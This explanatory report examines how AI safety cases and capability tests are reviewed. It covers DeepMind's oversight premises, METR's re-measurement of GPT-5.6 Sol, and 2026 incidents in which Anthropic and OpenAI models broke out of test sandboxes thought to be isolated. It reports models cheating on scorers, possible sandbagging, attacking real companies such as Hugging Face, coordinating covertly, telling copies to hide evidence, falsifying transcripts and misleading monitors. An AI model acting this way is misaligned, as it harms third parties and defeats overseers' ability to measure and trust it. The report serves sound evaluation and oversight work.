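Six reviewers each worked on the safety case for about a day a week over three months, or about four person-months in total. Some had never worked on a safety case. Phuong clarified the main claim before they began, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

The team used Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Bloomfield also worked on the review, so the team was not a neutral judge of the method. The method has authors search for defeaters and record their answers.

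For the explosives store, one defeater would be that somebody may have built a house nearby since the survey. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes ways to deal with such a doubt. The owner could defeat it by sending a surveyor who finds no new house, mitigate it by storing less explosive, or accept it as a residual doubt, along with its risk. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that authors who dismiss a defeater should write down why, so that reviewers can check their reasoning.

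Barrett and colleagues listed 20 defeaters for DeepMind's safety case. Phuong and colleagues had already noted ten of them, including the possibility that an AI could avoid oversight by acting faster than people. However, they had neither resolved these ten nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, a safety case in that state is unfinished.

### Tracing the premise about human oversight

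One premise in DeepMind's diagram of the argument is "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". This premise explains why the safety case sets such a high bar for stealth. If ordinary supervision stops all but the most skilled human saboteurs, an AI under similar supervision would have to be just as skilled to cause severe harm. If the premise is false, a much less skilled model might be dangerous, and a model's poor results on the stealth tests would be less reassuring.

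The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the support for this premise. Barrett and colleagues looked for both in the paper and found no formal threat modelling, worked examples, case studies or data on the point. The closest they found was a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their company.

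The paper describes three threats, in which a model sabotages code, research or decisions. The reviewers called these a useful starting point. But the threats concern what an AI might try to do, not how well supervision works on people.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that the premise was an intuitive analogy. The analogy assumes that ordinary supervision has worked in the past, that companies will watch AI agents at least as closely as employees, and that AIs resemble people in the ways that matter for supervision. DeepMind's own defeaters cast doubt on the last two assumptions. For example, a company might choose weaker oversight to save money, or an AI might write code too advanced for human reviewers to understand.

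This check can show that the stated support for a premise is missing, but not that the premise is false.

### Whether CrowdStrike and Knight Capital refute the premise

To show that the premise was false, the reviewers looked for people under ordinary supervision who had caused severe harm, and found two cases that didn't require exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, causing losses of more than $460 million.

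The safety case does not define "severe harm", so whether these cases count depends on the definition used. The reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the financial threshold, so it isn't a counterexample by the reviewers' definition.

The CrowdStrike outage probably is one. The reviewers put the losses in Britain alone at $2 billion or more, but they cite an article whose headline gives only an upper estimate, that the outage could cost "up to £2.3bn". In another paper, DeepMind described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold open. Even the CrowdStrike outage might not meet that standard.

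Both cases were also accidents, whereas most of the safety case's text is about deliberate, covert harm. An accident shows that a harmful change can get past a company's controls, but not that a saboteur could easily get one past them. Suppose the controls miss one harmful change in 1,000. A company whose staff make thousands of honest mistakes will probably have an accident eventually, but a saboteur who tries once has a 0.1% chance of success. An AI that submits 1,000 harmful changes has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.999^1000), if each looks like an honest mistake and nobody becomes suspicious. The accidents are therefore more worrying for AI than for people, and DeepMind had noted that AI agents may have more opportunities to cause harm.

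The main claim in the diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming. The reviewers understood this breadth to be intentional, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. CrowdStrike is a fair counterexample to that assumption if its losses count as severe, but it does not refute the narrower claim that a deliberate saboteur would need exceptional stealth. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) restates the premise about the two abilities but adds "via scheming", which excludes accidents.

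The reviewers mention a better counterexample only in passing. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion closing out unauthorised positions that one of its traders had concealed. The trader deliberately deceived his supervisors, and the loss was far above $1 billion. A defender of the premise could reply that he was exceptionally stealthy. That reply is hard to judge because the safety case doesn't define "top human-level stealth" precisely.

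### What the sources on situational awareness support

The safety case attributes its premise about situational awareness to "expert consensus" and cites two works. One is a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra about a model that learns to deceive its overseers by reasoning about how they train and use it. Barrett and colleagues agreed that her report supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness. But the report doesn't establish how much awareness the model would need or how to measure it.

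The other is a 2024 paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues, who also treat situational awareness as important for deception. They also discuss failures that don't require it, such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The safety case cites the paper for the first point but doesn't mention the second.

DeepMind cited three more papers to show that experts disagree about the level of situational awareness required. Two mainly measure situational awareness without specifying how much would be dangerous, and the third only partly supports DeepMind's threshold. Together, the sources support the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. Two works would be weak evidence of a consensus even if both fully supported the premise.

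If scheming takes less awareness than DeepMind's tests require, a model could fail the tests and still be unsafe. A model may also need less awareness if its instructions contain the relevant facts or if it has too much access.

### Weighing the test results

The reviewers counted about three distinct tests among the 11 for situational awareness. In nine of the 11, the model has to notice that it can't finish the task without changing a configuration file. By the 3/n rule, a model that fails 50 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 6%.

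The reviewers tried to weigh the results formally by asking how much more likely each result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. As an invented example, suppose a model without situational awareness fails a test 95% of the time, while a model that has it fails 50% of the time for other reasons, such as clumsiness with tools. One failure then favours the claim by a factor of 1.9, which raises the probability that the model lacks situational awareness from 50% to about 66%. Nine independent failures would multiply the odds by 1.9^9, or about 323, and raise the probability to 99.7%. If the nine tests are effectively one test repeated, the probability should stay close to 66%.

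Barrett and colleagues published verbal ratings instead of numbers because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. They found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked the specific behaviours tested, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. The two people who did this work said it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but its outputs were not directly useful. The team recommends trying it if time permits.

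A model might also underperform on purpose, which could affect all the tests at once. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did not rule it out. Errors in the two sets of tests would then not be independent, so the chance that both are wrong could be much higher than the 1% in the earlier example. The problem may be growing. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google's October 2026 model shows much more awareness of being tested, though it is unclear how much this affects its results.

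One of the reviewers' objections is too broad, because it would rule out any safety case that relied on behavioural tests alone, however good the tests were. They wrote that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which nobody can establish just by observing a system's behaviour. By the 3/n rule, establishing such a probability would take three billion trials without a failure. The reviewers do say that the shortcomings they found reflect the state of the field.

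### What the reviewers could not find out

The public documents did not make clear whether the safety case covered the language model alone or the model together with its tools, memory and safeguards. The reviewers drew up their own description of a deployed system with 11 components and concluded that DeepMind's tests covered only one, the language model. The version was also uncertain, since Google tested a preview from March 2025 but applied its conclusion to versions up to June.

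The reviewers also could not tell where the model would be used. The safety case refers to "internal deployment", which could mean within DeepMind or across all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products used by billions of people. A mistake or act of sabotage could do far more damage across Google than within DeepMind alone.

They also could not tell whether anyone had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's documentation cites the safety case, but the September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory and gives no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. This suggests that the release did not formally depend on the safety case, although that version of the framework came out after the model.

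The answer affects how harshly to judge the document. Barrett and colleagues applied the standards for a deployment decision and criticised the lack of a hazard log and numerical risk targets, which few people would expect in a research paper. The two premises are poorly supported either way. A DeepMind employee could probably have settled all these uncertainties in one meeting.

### Recommendations and DeepMind's response

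Most of the reviewers' recommendations to developers would prevent this kind of guesswork. A developer should state which decision a safety case supports, which version and setting it covers, and what changes would invalidate it. It should identify the weakest parts of its argument, much as METR asked Anthropic to say which evidence its conclusions depended on. If some evidence is confidential, the developer should say that it exists, explain its role and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. The reviewers also want safety cases to name the organisation as the author instead of individual employees, because the organisation is responsible for the release and criticising individuals is uncomfortable.

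The reviewers advise others to analyse the risks themselves before reading the developer's analysis, and to work alone before comparing notes. Many of their main concerns emerged when they first read the paper. If they had been in closer contact with the developer, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it.

The review also praises the safety case for its clear argument, thoughtful tests and unusual openness about its weaknesses. DeepMind released the tests for others to use. Outsiders could trace the premises only because the company had published its reasoning in detail. Its other documents on the same model disclosed less. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports complaints that an early model card lacked substantive detail about outside testing. DeepMind told Fortune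 that it stood by its testing and reporting.

DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review, but Google has continued to use the argument. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) cites the "threat modeling" in Phuong and colleagues' paper as its reason for thinking that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness. Outside testers had found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google judged this very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. It had solved three of the 11 situational awareness tests and one of the four stealth tests.

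Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the review, answers one of the reviewers' questions by defining internal deployment as use by Google employees. It also sets a formal threshold for stealth and situational awareness. Google must assess the remaining risk from any model that reaches this threshold, including the risk from the model's most sensitive internal uses. If a model reaches none of the framework's thresholds, Google will accept the risk, reasoning that the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm.

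## GPT-5.6 Sol: re-measuring what a model can do

Google's and Anthropic's safety arguments both depend partly on what a model cannot yet do. Anyone with access to the model can check such a claim by testing it again, without seeing any training records. METR tried this in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It calculated how long a task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, the model could complete half the time. The same set of test runs gave 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

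### From timed people to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure that METR used. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. It measures difficulty, not how long the model works. When models finish a task, they are usually several times faster than a person would be. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, at about 110 minutes.

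METR hires people to do the tasks and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the length is √(2 × 8), or four hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

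The model then attempts each of about 230 tasks several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR (2026) fits a curve to the results. A compact way to write its formula is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance that the model passes a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. A computer searches for the values of h and β that make the model's actual passes and fails most probable.

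Suppose a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The curve with h = 4 hours and β = 1 fits these results exactly, so the model's 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. Neither figure is a limit on what the model can do. If it makes ten independent attempts at a 16-hour task, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8^10), which matters if the task is dangerous and one success is enough to cause harm.

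### How much the figure can move

The human times are among the weakest inputs. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). It later compared estimates with real times for tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the best available figure, so a task listed at 16 hours might really take four.

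METR thinks this noise probably exaggerates the horizons of the strongest models. Its rough, very uncertain correction lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found an error that makes horizons look too short. METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts, which understates the difficulty of tasks that people often fail. Accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

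ErnestScribbler also found that the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That makes sense, because if every task were half as long as METR thinks, all the horizons would halve and the trend would stay the same. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon, but a safety case for one model depends on that model's horizon.

The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizon. As an experiment, METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. The real results included a few failures on very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve slope more gently and reach 50% at a longer task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted a more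 flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

These problems get worse near the top of the range, where there are few tasks to fit the curve to. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of METR's 228 tasks last 16 hours or more. Since May 2026, METR has warned that results above 16 hours on these tasks are unreliable. Britain's AI Security Institute had the same problem in its tests of hacking ability, where two models passed nearly all the longest tasks even with a limit on how much text they could process. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier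 projections* (2026) reports that without this limit, the institute could not have calculated a reliable horizon.

### Three scores for the same attempts

METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

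To find such attempts, METR searches the runs with language models and keywords as well as by hand, and several people review whatever turns up. Then it has to decide what a cheat is worth. An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of three task lengths:

| Task length | Honest passes | Cheats | Honest fails | Pass rate, cheats as fails | Pass rate, cheats discarded | Pass rate, cheats as passes |
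|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 | 0 | 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 63% | 70% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 4 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 60% |
| **50% horizon from the fitted curve** | | | | **4 hours** | **about 7 hours** | **about 49 hours** |

Only six of the 30 attempts involve cheating, but the horizon changes by a factor of 12. The cheating is concentrated in the long tasks, which have the most influence on where the curve crosses 50%. In the last column, the model still passes 60% of the longest tasks, so the curve crosses 50% at a task length longer than any in the data, and the crossing point depends on the curve's formula.

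METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol follow the same pattern:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is about nine times the length of the longest task in the set.

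The standard method gives GPT-5.6 Sol too low a score if the model could have done some of the tasks properly but cheated anyway. It may also give too high a score, since any cheat the reviewers missed counts as a pass. Discarding the cheats is fair only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could have solved as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding them would inflate its score, because METR would be removing attempts that would otherwise have failed.

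Counting cheats as passes measures how often the model can get a pass by any means. Someone worried about sabotage might care about that, because finding a hidden test and writing code to expose it takes skills that a saboteur could use. But this measure is poor evidence that the model can carry out a 270-hour project, since a shortcut may take very little work.

A developer arguing that its model is too weak to be dangerous would prefer the 11.3-hour figure, and could cite METR's usual method to support it. METR also published the other two figures, so readers can see how much the estimate depends on the scoring. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so another tester could get a different time horizon from the same model by phrasing the tasks differently. A cleaner figure would require closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks.

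### What METR relied on instead

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and fell short of the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It thought the model was not far ahead of others at software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on scores that OpenAI had supplied from other benchmarks.

This is weaker support than a successful re-measurement would have been. The benchmark scores came from OpenAI, which made the model METR was assessing. The trend is a good guide to what a typical new model can do, but a particular model is tested partly to find out whether it is typical. If GPT-5.6 Sol had also cheated on OpenAI's benchmarks, its scores would probably have been too high, and they still did not look far out of line with the trend. That is somewhat reassuring, unless the model was deliberately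 underperforming.

METR was also somewhat reassured that the model cheated openly. OpenAI had detected the model misbehaving inside the company and told METR about it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems, such as a model systematically seeking power. METR added that it might worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, the model had already told another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

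Later models seem to cheat less. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a test by the security company Gray Swan, which put models in 25 situations where they could cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. A low rate makes the next time horizon easier to measure if the cheating has really stopped, which Gray Swan's rates alone cannot show.

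### The harder tasks of November 2026

METR has since added tasks that take people much longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a six-month-old measurement is too low by a factor of about three, so a safety case that cites a horizon for "current models" quickly goes out of date.

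The November result weakly favours the lowest of the three June figures. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true horizon had been 71 hours, the best public models should have scored well above 27 hours five months later. The evidence is weak because METR had changed the tasks and the intervals are wide.

METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Research requires a lot of this kind of judgement, so a long time horizon on tasks with checkable answers may overstate how close a model is to replacing a researcher.

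OpenAI's internal figures also suggest a shorter time horizon than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%. These rates would put the 50% horizon at around two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. Some of the gap may arise because METR's testers are new to each task, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. Work that takes those researchers two hours could take a newcomer far longer. METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, and Kwa and colleagues found that models do worse on messy tasks.

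### Test questions in the training data

A test score can also mislead if the questions were in the model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60% of questions it was not trained on. If its training data included 20 of a test's 100 questions and it reproduces the correct answers to all of them, it will get those 20 right plus 60% of the other 80, for a score of 68%.

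This error is on the safe side when the argument is that a model is too weak to be dangerous. It does more damage when a high score is evidence of safety, as in a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests. It can also hide a jump in ability. If contamination has raised an older model's score from 70% to 80%, a newer model with an uncontaminated score of 82% will look like a small improvement.

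Developers often state that they did not train on a test. An outsider can check this by writing new questions of the same kind and comparing the model's scores on the old and new sets. The new questions have to be as hard as the old ones, which the tester can judge by giving both sets to people or to a model trained before the old test appeared. The tester also needs enough questions. In the example above, distinguishing a score of 68% from one of 60% at two standard errors would take nearly 300 questions in each set.

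A tester can alter an old question by changing a number or a condition so that the published answer becomes wrong. If the model still gives the published answer, it has probably memorized it. But a model that learned the method from a leaked solution may pass the altered version too. Searching the training data for long passages from the test is more direct, but usually only the developer can do it. A search for exact wording will also miss translations and paraphrases.

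METR used a simpler comparison to look for signs of contamination in its own tasks. It had published 34 of its 228 tasks, about 15%, and asked that nobody train on them. In March 2026 it recalculated each model's horizon using only the private tasks. The 50% horizon changed by no more than 5% to 10% for most models, and sometimes it rose. For Claude Opus 4.6 it fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

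Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the success rate had risen from zero to 100% on one of these tasks and from 25% to 100% on another. Contamination could produce jumps like these, so METR asked Anthropic, which replied that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench, and Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a handful of tasks can change a horizon.

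That is a reasonable reading, but the comparison could not show whether it is correct, because all five RE-Bench tasks are public and METR had no private tasks of the same kind to compare them with. Removing the public tasks removed both a possible source of contamination and the type of work the model was best at. Testing the model on new research tasks built to the same pattern would have separated the two effects.

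A developer can also improve its score without seeing the questions. The online post *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long at the time, and that most of them came from a collection with published descriptions. Many were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises. A company could write or buy many similar problems and train its model on them. It might do so simply because customers want the same skills. A search of its training data would find none of METR's questions, and the company could truthfully deny having trained on them. METR's private tasks would give little protection if they were of the same types. To find out how far the model's ability extends, a tester would need kinds of tasks that the developer had not trained it on.

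## AI test environments wrongly believed to be isolated

To measure how well a model can hack, developers run it without the safeguards that would normally block an attack. They consider this acceptable because the model works in a sandbox, a computing environment that should have no connection to anyone's real systems. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during tests in sandboxes wrongly believed to be isolated.

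### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside company, Irregular, supplied the environments. Anthropic told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between the two companies and said neither had known about the open connection.

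OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and found three incidents the following day. Out of 141,006 runs, six had led to break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published its findings, and neither had noticed anything.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model broke into an application at the third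 organisation.

Anthropic at first dated the earliest incidents to April. In August, while preparing records for METR, it found a set of runs that its first search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The belief that the test environments were isolated had therefore been false, at least in some tests, over about six months. The figure of 141,006 counted only the runs that the first search had picked out as possibly having internet access.

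### "It thought this was a simulation"

In July Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed the package registry was part of the exercise. Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but it then persuaded itself that the internet it could see was simulated. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

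The company later said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said. It had since shown each of the environment's responses to separate copies of Mythos 5, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated about 1% of them as signs of a real system and 72% as simulated, and had not addressed whether the system was real for the other 27%.

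That comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies had to answer the question and had not read the false statement about internet access. But the false statement only partly excuses the bias. If a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, then sees five independent signs that are each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the odds that the internet is real rise by a factor of 3^5, or 243, which raises the probability from 1% to about 71%.

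In a second experiment, Anthropic tested whether the belief had caused the behaviour. It added evidence that the internet was real, then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. The model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when told outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of reruns.

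So the model did respond to certainty, but it was willing to continue while any doubt remained. Anthropic acknowledges that starting the reruns partway through is a weakness, because the model may partly be continuing what it was already doing. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the open connection.

The research model, the newest of the three, had stopped its attack when it recognised that its target was a real company, and Anthropic had cautiously taken this as a sign of improvement. Anthropic also had to qualify that interpretation, because when it reran the model from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

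### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI used a hacking test called ExploitGym to assess GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly persistent internal model that it never meant to release. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of one of the models working on its own task. They were supposed to have no contact with the internet or each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

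OpenAI reports that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account at a second company and broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal. Other agents attacked OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

OpenAI had evidence against its premise long before this:

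| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents have reached the internet, and an OpenAI team notices at around this time |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | A supporting service fails, and OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of it and makes repairs |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
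| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in |

So the premise had been wrong for about eight weeks, not counting any time it was true after the July repairs. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July. As with the 737 MAX, people who needed the relevant fact lacked it even though others in the organisation had it. By the time OpenAI realised what had happened, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

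Another doubtful assumption behind the test was that its tasks could be solved. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal evaluations. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

### What a false isolation premise does to a test

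A hacking test with a live internet connection is a risky deployment, because the safeguards are off and the model has instructions to attack something. A low rate of harm per run is little reassurance when developers run so many of these tests. Six of 141,006 runs were harmful, or about one in 23,500, and they resulted in three incidents. If some of the 141,006 runs had no internet access, the rate among those that did must be higher.

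The scores also become doubtful, because a model that can look things up may do better than it could alone, and one that spends hours on the wrong target may do worse. At OpenAI, METR found that agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any of their tasks, and that the scoring program would have accepted it. The agents held back only because they wrongly expected a stricter scorer. A high score from such a run would have been weak evidence of the skill the test was meant to measure.

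Evidence about the model's character is the hardest to recover. If Mythos 5 sincerely believed its victims were simulated, its attack is little evidence of how it would treat real people, and repairing the sandbox might be enough. If it would have attacked even knowing they were real, the same transcript is evidence against any safety argument that relies on the model's good behaviour. The model's own explanation cannot settle which is true. Anthropic found that some of its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also came to accept that the environment was simulated.

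In a safe, simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. The lower rate is encouraging, but because the models recognized the simulation, it doesn't show what they would do to a real target.

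### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine its agents' behaviour while its own investigation was under way. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research planned to spend two days at its offices, but spent six over three visits because the first sets of data were incomplete.

| Visit | Transcripts of agents' runs | Share of the relevant activity covered |
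|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | About 30% of messages on the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,200 more, some overlapping | A little over 90% of all messages |

OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from a separate, nearly complete copy of the agents' messages and tried to find the run that had produced each one. They could trace only three of the 15 that concerned Hugging Face. Because the sample was so small, the true share of such messages that could be traced might have been anywhere from about 7% to 45%, still less than half. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and put the share at roughly 30%.

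OpenAI then supplied every run that matched a simple search for contact with the message board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action, and six more to a likely or certain author. This is a good way to check a coverage claim because it compares one record with another that OpenAI had not selected in the same way. A reviewer at Hamaoka had no comparable list of the simulations that Chubu had left out.

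The extra data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They found clear cases in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases were small, obvious tests, though METR could not rule out subtler ones.

### What the investigators could not see

OpenAI set the study period, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigation was limited to seven agreed questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they collaborated or concealed anything, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test had contributed. The investigators could not examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate. The events in May and the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure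 were also out of scope.

The investigators could not run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from accessing the model. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could request data, but could not search OpenAI's systems directly.

The investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI. Sol was also the other model in the attack, so the investigation depended on a tool from the company whose model it was examining. METR found that Sol's analysis contained errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it covered, and METR could not rule out deliberate deception.

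OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets and withheld details of the internal model's training. METR said the cuts left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

Within these limits, the transcripts supported OpenAI's account of which two models were responsible and when Hugging Face cut them off. METR saw no sign of redaction, but it had only OpenAI's word that the supplied transcripts were complete and that no critical step had occurred between 26 June and 6 July.

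The published accounts differ on two points. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, while METR thought it was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI also says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, and guessed that a grader reading transcripts would have used the same kind of record. OpenAI's statement and METR's finding could both be true if OpenAI's systems read a different log. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was out of scope.

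Critics online said the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and asked why nobody independent was examining the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems. One argued that a review is not independent if the company can redact it and decide whether to invite the reviewers back, and wanted the law to require outside investigations of serious incidents. Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from calling in outsiders had influenced its judgement calls in drafting and editing.

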